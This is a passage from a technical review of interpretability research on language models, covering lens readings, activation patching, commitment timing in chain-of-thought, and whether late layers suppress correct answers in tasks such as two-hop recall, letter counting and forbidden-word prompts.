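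Looped models allow a cleaner test because they apply the same stack of layers several times. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (Mu and Wang, 2026) studied two Ouro models, which make four passes and can give an answer after each. A typical prompt listed facts such as "Bob has box D" and "Box D contains blue", then asked for the colour in Bob's box. After one pass, the models answered nearly all single-step questions correctly but got 42% (Ouro-1.4B) and 35% (Ouro-2.6B) of the two-hop questions wrong.

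Mu and Wang took questions that a model got wrong after the first pass and right after the third. At the last token, they copied the third pass's queries, the vectors that determine which earlier tokens each attention head draws on, into the first pass. Each layer received its own query from the third pass, so they didn't have to choose which layer to copy from and which to copy to. The first pass then ranked the right colour highest among the four options in 90% and 97% of cases. With queries from a different question, the rates were 24% and 21%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

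They also tested whether the queries carried the answer or only the bridge. They used pairs of prompts in which the same person had different boxes and the boxes held different colours. Suppose Bob has box D in the first prompt and box A in the second. When they copied queries from the first prompt into the run on the second, the model most often gave the colour that the second prompt assigned to box D (45% and 48% of cases). It gave the first prompt's own answer in only 13% and 8%. The queries therefore seem to have supplied mainly the box to look up, and the receiving run then looked up its colour. In Ouro-2.6B, another 35% of outputs followed the position of the answer's line in the list, so the queries may partly encode a position instead of a box.

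This evidence is stronger than the original back-patching result but narrower. The facts were in the prompt, whereas the LLaMA and Pythia models had to recall them. On ordinary two-hop questions with supporting passages, the queries repaired 34% of failures in Ouro-2.6B, compared with 19% for queries from other questions, and had almost no effect in Ouro-1.4B. In two models without loops, the benefit over the control was 1.7 points in one and at most 8.9 points in the other. Because the queries came from the third pass, they also carried results from extra computation.

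### Texas at two tokens

Zahedi and colleagues compared readings with interventions on two-hop questions in the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B-it. The model correctly answered 25 of 46 questions about U.S. cities and 30 of 51 about cities elsewhere. In most of its errors, it gave the intermediate answer instead of the final one. Asked for the capital of the state containing Tampa, for example, it said "Florida".

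At the city token in U.S. questions the model answered correctly, the Jacobian lens first ranked the correct state among its top five words at a median of layer 7, compared with layer 22 for the logit lens. Neither lens ever ranked a wrong state in its top five at that token. Because the Jacobian lens shows information about the state 15 layers earlier, an apparent delay can come from the readout. A researcher using only the logit lens might conclude that the first step finishes two thirds of the way through the model, leaving too few layers for the second.

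To test whether the model used this information, Zahedi and colleagues removed the Jacobian-lens direction for "Texas" from the hidden state at "Dallas" in layer 21 and added the direction for "California". The answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". Such swaps produced the new state's capital in 92% of 40 U.S. pairs (confidence interval 82% to 100%), about as often as copying the whole hidden state from a question about a city in the new state. Swaps using logit-lens directions worked 38% of the time, and random changes never worked.

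Under the Jacobian lens, "Texas" also became readable at the answer position at about layer 23, and the capital followed at layer 27. Swapping the state at the answer position produced the new state's capital in at most 8% of U.S. pairs. Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model computes the capital from the information at the city token and doesn't use "Texas" at the answer position.

The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second is less certain because the failed swap on the Dallas question made the model output "California". The intervention may have promoted the state's name so strongly that it hid any effect on the capital. The answer position may also have already received information about Austin by that layer, which the swap left in place. Copying the whole hidden state at the answer position did change the answer from layer 25 onwards, which is where the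 handoff occurs on these questions, but that copy could have carried either the U.S. state or its capital.

The order in which words become readable also doesn't reliably show how the model reached its answer. For cities outside the United States, the capital appeared at the answer position no later than the country in 77% of cases, which suggests the model had memorized a direct link between city and capital. Yet swapping the country at the city token redirected 98% of those answers. Either the model uses the country on these questions, or the swap activated a route it doesn't normally need.

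Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, report a more extreme mismatch on questions with up to four steps. On four-step questions in Llama 3 8B, Patchscopes first found the final answer at layer 4.2 of the last token on average, earlier than it found the first bridge at the subject token (layer 5.6). Two-step questions showed no such inversion. They infer that models recall likely answers early from the wording of the whole question, and that back-patching helps by restoring this recall when it is too weak. They used only questions for which the model answered every single step correctly, but this doesn't exclude shortcuts, and early Patchscopes outputs are noisy. Still, an early reading of the final answer doesn't prove that the model has completed the earlier steps.

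### Late in layers or late in tokens

A model that writes out its reasoning runs through all its layers again for every token. Once it has written "Texas", that word enters the next pass at the first layer, so every layer can use it. Writing a step therefore does what back-patching attempts, without anyone having to choose which layers to patch.

An answer can form late in layers or late in tokens. If "Austin" first becomes readable at layer 27 of the question's last token, it is late in layers but early in tokens, because the model has written nothing yet. If it becomes readable only after the model writes "Texas", it is late in tokens, even if it appears at layer 10.

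The results of Venhoff and colleagues fit this account. When they asked for step-by-step reasoning, the accuracy of the image model Pixtral-Large rose from 56% to 71%, while its text backbone improved only from 68% to 72%. LLaVA-1.5-7B did not benefit, going from 19% to 18%.

Zahedi and colleagues measured lateness in tokens by asking Gemma-3-4B-it 400 questions and telling it to think step by step. One question asked for the capital of the country where the Sydney Opera House is located. The Jacobian lens ranked "Canberra" first at the question mark from layer 25, before the model had written "Australia". They counted an answer as readable early if a lens ranked it first at any layer, on any token before the reasoning began. As a control, they applied the same test to a plausible wrong answer. The table covers the 258 questions that the model answered correctly.

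| Type of question | Correct answers | Readable early, logit lens | Readable early, Jacobian lens | Wrong-answer control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval of one fact | 80 | 89% | 92% | at most 5% |
| Two facts | 44 | 39% | 43% | at most 5% |
| Deduction and tracking changes | 73 | 53% | 63% | at most 5% |
| Putting objects in order | 61 | 7% | 5% | 16–20% |

The control makes it unlikely that the lenses were only detecting the kind of word the question called for. So for retrieval, the model usually had the answer, or at least ranked it highly, before it wrote any reasoning.

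In the ordering puzzles, the prompt names all the objects, so a lens can rank one first simply because the model has just read it. When there were several wrong answers, the researchers also scored the highest-ranked one, which may explain why the control exceeds the right answer. Neither lens found any sign of the right answer at any token of the question before the reasoning began. Both lenses could have missed it, but it seems more likely that the model worked out the order as it wrote. Making the model answer without any reasoning would help test this. If its accuracy fell to chance, it probably needed the written steps.

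Zahedi and colleagues made no edits in this experiment, so they don't claim that the model used the early answers. The model might have "Canberra" at the question mark and then derive it again from the written word "Australia". Researchers could test this by replacing "Canberra" with another capital in the question's states and checking whether the final answer changes. If it doesn't, the early answer had little influence on the output, at least through the part of the state that the swap changed.

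### Commitment before the answer is written

Researchers have to specify which answer they mean before asking when a model commits to it. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish the true answer, the answer the model eventually gives, and the answer it currently prefers, which can all differ. For example, the true answer to "Is 17 larger than 15?" is "yes", and a model might favour "yes" after ten tokens but eventually write "no". Li and colleagues' lens threshold, described earlier, tracked only the correct answer's token, so it could not detect commitment to a wrong answer.

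For a yes-or-no question, Zhang and colleagues measure the current preference after $t$ written tokens as

$$\delta_t = \ln P_t(\text{yes})-\ln P_t(\text{no})$$

where each probability is the model's own probability of continuing with a specified phrase for that answer. A value of 2 means that "yes" has 88% of the probability that the two answers share. Let $a_t$ be the preferred answer at token $t$, $a^*$ the answer eventually given, and $\tau_{\text{onset}}$ the first token at which a reader could identify that answer from the text. The commitment time is

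$$\tau_{\text{commit}}=\min\{t<\tau_{\text{onset}}: |\delta_t|\ge 2,\; a_s=a^*\text{ for all } t\le s<\tau_{\text{onset}}\}$$

and the lead is $\tau_{\text{onset}}-\tau_{\text{commit}}$. For example, suppose the model writes "yes" at token 8, and $\delta_t$ over the first seven tokens is 0.4, 2.3, −0.5, 1.1, 2.6, 1.5 and 3.0. Token 2 passes the threshold, but the preference reverses at token 3. The model commits at token 5, which gives a lead of 3 tokens.

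The measurements used Qwen3-4B-Instruct on simple arithmetic questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even. The model had to write several lines before its verdict, which appeared after 37–54 tokens on average across four versions of the task. The average lead was 17–31 tokens. In the version with the most errors, where 84% of answers were right, the model also committed to eight wrong answers, with an average lead of 19 tokens. The measure therefore tracks the answer the model will give, whether or not it is correct.

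Using probabilities avoids a circular test. If a model always writes its most probable next token, restarting it from any point in its own response reproduces the rest of that response, so getting the same answer from every restart doesn't show when the model reached it.

A lead doesn't show that the written reasoning was unnecessary. If the model writes on its third line that the sum is 24, a human reader also knows the verdict from then on, before the model formally states it. The measure may also include computation that the model hadn't yet done at that point in the original response. If the scored phrase begins with "Verdict:", for instance, the model processes that word before it assigns a probability to "yes". Because the definition uses the eventual answer, researchers can identify the commitment time only after the response is complete.

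Zhang and colleagues also tried to change the preference by steering the residual stream. Steering shifted $\delta_t$ slightly but rarely reversed the preferred answer, and it didn't reliably change the written verdict. The preference predicts the verdict well, but the experiment doesn't show that changing the preference at that point would change what the model writes.

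## Right answers that are encoded but not given

A model can also give a wrong answer even though the right one was visible through the lens, or decodable by a probe, in its middle layers. Researchers often call both patterns suppression, but these patterns can have other causes. The wrong answer's score may grow faster than the right one's, or the right information may never reach the answer position in a usable form.

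### Lowered answers and growing rivals

Suppose "Paris" leads "London" by 2 logits before the last layer and trails it by 2 afterwards. The table shows three ways this can happen, with the average logit of all other tokens as a reference.

| | "Paris" | "London" | Average of other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the last layer | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| After, if the layer lowers "Paris" | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| After, if the layer raises "London" | 8 | 10 | 0 |
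| After, if the layer lowers everything except "London" | 4 | 6 | −4 |

In all three cases, "Paris" falls from 88% to 12% of the two cities' combined probability. But it falls relative to the other tokens only in the first. The last two rows give identical probabilities because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. A drop in the raw logit of "Paris" is therefore not enough to show suppression. Researchers also need to check whether it dropped relative to tokens that aren't competing for the answer.

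Removing the responsible component doesn't settle the matter either. The model would answer "Paris" again whether the component had lowered "Paris" or raised "London".

### Intermediate predictions that later layers overturn

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, studied the effect of misleading examples in a prompt. They gave eleven models text to classify, preceded by up to 40 labelled examples. In some prompts, every example had a systematically wrong label, such as "negative" for every positive review. They used the logit lens to measure accuracy at each layer.

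In the early layers, accuracy was similar with right and wrong examples, but it then diverged at about the same depth for almost every dataset. In GPT-J, this happened between layers 13 and 14. With wrong examples, the reading at layer 16 was more accurate than the full model on all but one dataset. Halawi and colleagues call this overthinking.

To find the cause, they set the outputs of GPT-J's later components to zero and averaged the accuracy over 14 datasets:

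| Removed after layer 16 | Accuracy with wrong examples | Accuracy with right examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| MLPs | 38.0% | 65.8% |
| Attention heads | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Both | 47.7% | 64.0% |

Late attention accounts for nearly all of the harm in GPT-J. Removing late heads helped less in GPT-2 XL (42.0% to 46.1%) and did not help in GPT-NeoX-20B (45.2% to 44.4%).

They next looked for heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new input. They chose five such heads in GPT-J using a toy task about plants, sports and animals, then removed them and tested the model on the 14 other datasets. The accuracy gap between prompts with correct and incorrect labels shrank by 38.9% on average, while accuracy with correct labels fell only slightly. Removing five random heads barely reduced the gap. This is good causal evidence because the heads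 were chosen on a different task and the random removals control for general damage to the model.

The evidence points more to a rise in the wrong answer's logit than to suppression of the right answer's. On the toy task, the five heads increased the wrong label's logit relative to the right label's by 6.5, compared with −0.04 for random sets of heads. Lowering the right label's logit could produce the same difference, but these heads attend to wrong labels in the prompt, so they are probably copying them.

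It is also unclear how strongly the early layers encoded the right answer. For tasks with two classes, Halawi and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if the right label's probability was above that label's median across the dataset, so the label didn't have to rank highly among all tokens. When they replaced "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B" in a sentiment task, early readings no longer beat chance. The early accuracy therefore depended on the label words' ordinary meanings, and a loose association between cheerful reviews and the word "positive" might be enough to explain it.

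### Heads that lower a predicted word

Some attention heads lower the logits of specific tokens. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes one in GPT-2 Small, head 7 in layer 10. When earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the prompt, this head attends to the word and lowers its logit. For example, after "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris and the Colosseum is in", earlier layers might predict "Paris" again, and a head of this kind would lower its logit. The study also found copy suppression in GPT-2 Medium and, more weakly, in Pythia models.

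A late component that lowers a token's logit does not necessarily cause errors, and often helps the model. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tested heads that lower the logit of a repeated name in models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Replacing the head's output with its average cut the mean logit difference in favour of the right name from 3.79 to 1.13 in the smallest model and from 3.23 to 1.63 in the largest. Accuracy was still 78% in the smallest model and 99% in the largest, so other components also supported the right name. During training, the head's effect was weak when performance was at its lowest and became strong around the time performance recovered.

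Copy suppression also complicates removal tests. If researchers remove head 7, the repeated word keeps its high score, which can trigger a second suppressing head in layer 11. *Copy Suppression* estimates that this second head accounts for up to half of the first head's indirect effect, so a removal test may need to target both heads.

*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) provides a clear test of suppression in a model that solves Sudoku. It identified three heads that seemed to suppress digits already used in a particular part of the grid. If so, removing a head should make those illegal digits more likely there. Replacing each head's output with its average over 1,280 other puzzles raised the digits' logits by 0.94–1.69, while the logits fell slightly in the control. General damage would be unlikely to produce this contrast. The test also measures the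 suppressed digits directly, not just the final answer.

### Letter counts

Datta and colleagues go further, claiming that in letter counting, models form the right count and later layers then suppress it. They trained a separate linear probe for each letter to predict how often it occurs in a word. At the word's last token, the probes averaged above 80% accuracy in most layers, while the models' own accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. The probes also succeeded when the model answered wrongly. None of the test words appeared in the probes' training data, so memorization is an unlikely explanation.

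The 80% and 33% figures aren't directly comparable. The models had to choose between counts of 1, 2 and 3, but the probes' data also included words without the letter, which may be easier to recognise. For rare letters, there may have been enough words for only two classes, in which case guessing would be right half the time.

A decodable count may reflect the word's spelling rather than an answer the model has computed. In Qwen2.5-3B, probes on the first layers predicted how many times a letter occurred within a single token with over 90% accuracy, which suggests that spelling information comes with the token. The state at "distribution" could therefore encode three *i*'s and two *t*'s whichever letter the prompt asks about. Researchers could check this by applying the probe for *i* to prompts that ask about *t*. If the probe still outputs three, it is detecting the word's spelling and not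 the answer to the question.

Accuracy was lower at the prompt's last token, where it stayed below 80% at every layer. Datta and colleagues interpret this as a moderate loss of information on the way to the answer position. In patching experiments, they found no attention head that specialised in carrying letter information there, and restoring any single layer's attention recovered less than 5% of the right answer's lead. These results fit another explanation, in which the model has the spelling but never computes the requested count.

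The models' answers fit that explanation too. Qwen2.5-3B answered "1" to nearly every question, while Llama-3.2-3B spread its answers almost evenly over the possible counts. A model that hadn't computed the count could easily do either.

The case for suppression therefore rests mainly on the logit lens. Datta and colleagues tracked the gap

$$\Delta_p = P(\text{model's output}) - P(\text{right count})$$

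through the layers, averaged over about 100 wrong outputs. In Qwen2.5-3B, they attribute about 4% of suppressed probability to the second-to-last MLP, 9% to the final layer's attention and 8% to its MLP. In Llama-3.2-3B, the final MLP accounts for about 7.5% and the other late components for almost nothing.

This gap would grow in any model that becomes confident in a wrong answer. Suppose "1" and the right answer, "2", each have a probability of 1% at some layer. If "1" then rises to 50% and "2" to 20%, the gap grows from 0 to 30 percentage points, although the right answer has become 20 times as probable. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that the measure combines a rise in the wrong answer with a fall in the right one. They also report that the final layer makes Qwen's usual answer, "1", about 30% more probable, which looks at least as much like a rise in the wrong answer as suppression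 of the right one.

Using only wrong outputs adds to the problem. The model's output is by definition its most probable token, so the gap for a wrong output must be positive at the final layer. When the output is correct, the two probabilities are the same, so the gap is zero at every layer and correct runs provide no useful comparison. A better measure would be the right count's logit minus the average logit of implausible counts, such as 7 and 8, in both correct and incorrect runs.

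Activation patching adds only modest support. Datta and colleagues patched one attention head in Qwen2.5-3B, which they place in the final layer. Copying its output from a prompt with the desired answer shifted the model's preference 10–15% in the wrong direction, which suggests that the head works against the right count in those prompts. But they didn't test whether the models would count correctly with this head removed, or with the removal of the late MLPs that their lens results implicate more widely.

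### Instructions not to say a word

In letter counting, it is uncertain whether the model ever had the answer. *Semantic Gravity Wells* avoids this problem by telling a model not to give an answer that it would otherwise give. The study ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,500 prompts with one-word answers, such as "The capital of France is", with and without an instruction not to use the expected word. With the instruction, the model's most probable answer still contained the forbidden word for 624 prompts, and the other 1,876 counted as successes.

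In layers 0–21, the logit lens gave the forbidden word almost no probability, with or without the instruction, both for prompts where the model obeyed and for prompts where it disobeyed. The two groups diverged in layers 22–27. The word's probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell when the model obeyed, but kept rising when it disobeyed. The table covers prompts where the word had a probability of at least 80% without the instruction. The last two columns show how much the final layer contributed to the word's logit.

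| Outcome | Prompts | Final probability without the instruction | With it | Final MLP | Final attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed | 465 | 0.93 | 0.22 | +9.7 | −1.2 |
| Disobeyed | 438 | 0.94 | 0.86 | +12.4 | −0.8 |

The study sorted the prompts by outcome, which guarantees some of the contrast. But the two groups looked almost the same without the instruction, so the forbidden word was about equally strong in both before the instruction had its effect.

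Even when the model obeyed, the final layer added a net 8.5 to the forbidden word's logit, so the word's appearance and later decline are not a clear case of suppression. Its probability could still fall if other words gained more, or if the state's growing scale brought the logits closer together. The word clearly had less support than when the same question was asked without the instruction. It is less certain whether the late layers lowered it relative to unrelated words, because the study reports contributions only for the forbidden word.

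To test which layers carried the effect, the study took 125 successes and 125 failures, spread over prompts of different difficulty. It copied the answer position's state from the run without the instruction into the run with it, one layer at a time, and measured the change in the forbidden word's probability:

| Outcome | Layers 0–17 | Layers 18–19 | Layers 20–23 | Layers 24–25 | Layers 26–27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
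| Obeyed | under 0.01 either way | +0.01 to +0.03 | +0.01 to +0.06 | +0.02 to +0.07 | +0.24 to +0.38 |
| Disobeyed | under 0.01 either way | −0.01 to 0.00 | −0.05 to −0.14 | −0.14 to −0.15 | −0.11 to −0.14 |

Copying the state after layer 27 from the run without the instruction reproduces that run's output, so the +0.38 at that layer is the instruction's whole effect on the successes and doesn't show where the effect arose. Copying the state after layer 25 recovered at most 0.07 of the 0.38. The last two layers still suppressed the word, presumably because they could use information about the instruction from other positions. Most of the suppression at the answer position therefore seems to happen in layers 26 and 27.

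In the patched failures, removing the instruction's influence made the forbidden word less likely on average, so the instruction had been raising its probability. Nearly all of this effect was already present at layer 24. Naming a word may therefore prime the model to say it, several layers before suppression would take hold. However, the instruction raised the word's probability in only 27% of all failures, and the patching sample overrepresented prompts where that was common.

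Copying only a layer's attention output changed the probability by at most 0.10. The study didn't patch MLP outputs, although the MLPs differed more between successes and failures. It therefore traces the effect to late layers but doesn't identify the components responsible.

The study also shows why an explanation of failures has to be checked against successes. The model paid more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but it also did so in 93% of successes, so this pattern doesn't by itself explain the failures.

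### Visual details that the model encodes but doesn't use

Errors can also occur when the model encodes the right information but doesn't retrieve it. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how common this is in models that answer questions about images. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in more than 6,000 images. If a model says that a red traffic light is green, for example, it may have failed to encode the red, or it may have encoded it without using it.

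They applied the unembedding to the states for the part of the image containing the object. At each layer, they measured how many of the alternative colours ranked below the right one, and a simple classifier combined these scores across layers. A second classifier checked whether the model had represented the object itself. They counted an error as a failure to use encoded information if both classifiers gave a positive result. These failures made up 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

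Since the classifiers can be wrong, Veikherman and colleagues also derived a lower bound. Let $\mu$ be the true share of errors where the information was encoded, and $u$ the share where the classifiers find nothing. Let $m$ be how often they miss information that is there, and $r$ how often they correctly find nothing when it isn't. Then

$$u = \mu m + (1-\mu)r \;\ge\; (1-\mu)r, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mu \ge 1-\frac{u}{r}$$

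For LLaVA, $u$ is 15.6%. Nobody can observe $r$ directly, because that would require knowing which errors lacked the information. Veikherman and colleagues added noise to the object in each image and measured how often the classifiers then detected nothing. They assume that $r$ is at least this high, which gives lower bounds of 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

The bounds are only as reliable as that assumption. LLaVA's bound implies that the classifiers found nothing in about 69% of the noisy images. If the true $r$ were 40%, the bound would fall to 61%, and if it were 20%, to 22%. The true $r$ could be lower than the noisy images suggest if the classifiers sometimes predict a property from the object's identity. Given a state that encodes only "banana", they might rank "yellow" highly even if the model hasn't encoded the colour in the picture. Noise could hide the banana as well as its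 colour, so this error would be less common on the noisy images than on the originals. However, the noise was mild enough to leave the right answer recognisable, and if the model still encoded it in many noisy images, the bound would be too low.

Even a correct bound wouldn't show that the models had formed the right answers. In these models, the image comes before the question, so the image states can't depend on the question. Those states may encode that the traffic light is red, but the model still has to find the traffic light and bring its colour to the answer position.

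Veikherman and colleagues increased the attention from text tokens to the object at every layer, to test whether the models could then make better use of this information. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the classifiers had detected the information and 12% of those where they hadn't, but it also made 4.7% of previously correct answers wrong. The difference between the two correction rates suggests that the classifiers detect something relevant, although errors in the first group may have been easier to correct. Since more attention to the object helped, the corrected errors probably came from weak retrieval, which can explain them without a later layer suppressing the right answer.

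### What would establish suppression

To show suppression, researchers first need to show that the right answer was present in a form that later layers could use. Halawi and colleagues argue that high accuracy under the logit lens is more meaningful than high probe accuracy, because the model later decodes its output from the same directions the lens reads. When only a probe finds the answer, as in letter counting, researchers need to test whether the model can use that state in another run.

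Researchers could test whether the answer-position state contains the count by copying it into a prompt that the model answers correctly with a number, such as "The number of wheels on a bicycle is". A second letter-counting prompt would be a poor choice, because the late layers might suppress the count there too. The copied state could be an average over many letter-counting prompts whose right answer is 3, with different words and letters so that no particular spelling dominates. If this average changes the output from "2" to "3", and the average for a count of 1 changes it to "1", the states contained a usable count.

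The next test is to remove the components said to suppress the answer. Researchers should choose the components using one set of words and test them on another. Accuracy should then rise for every count. If removing a late MLP only made Qwen2.5-3B answer "2" every time, the model would get every count of 2 right but score only a third on a test balanced across three counts. The right count's logit should also rise relative to those of implausible counts. Otherwise, the component may only have been raising the logit of "1" without suppressing the right answer.

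Controls also need to rule out general damage. Removing other components of similar size from the same layers shouldn't improve counting as much, and the model should still predict ordinary text well. This matters particularly for the final MLP, which contributes to every prediction.

A failed removal test is harder to interpret because accuracy could stay at 33% for two reasons. Another component may have taken over the suppression, as the second head does in GPT-2 Small, or the model may never have formed the right count. Removing the backup components too would help distinguish these explanations. If the averaged states also fail to change the answer to the bicycle question, it becomes more likely that the model had only the word's spelling.
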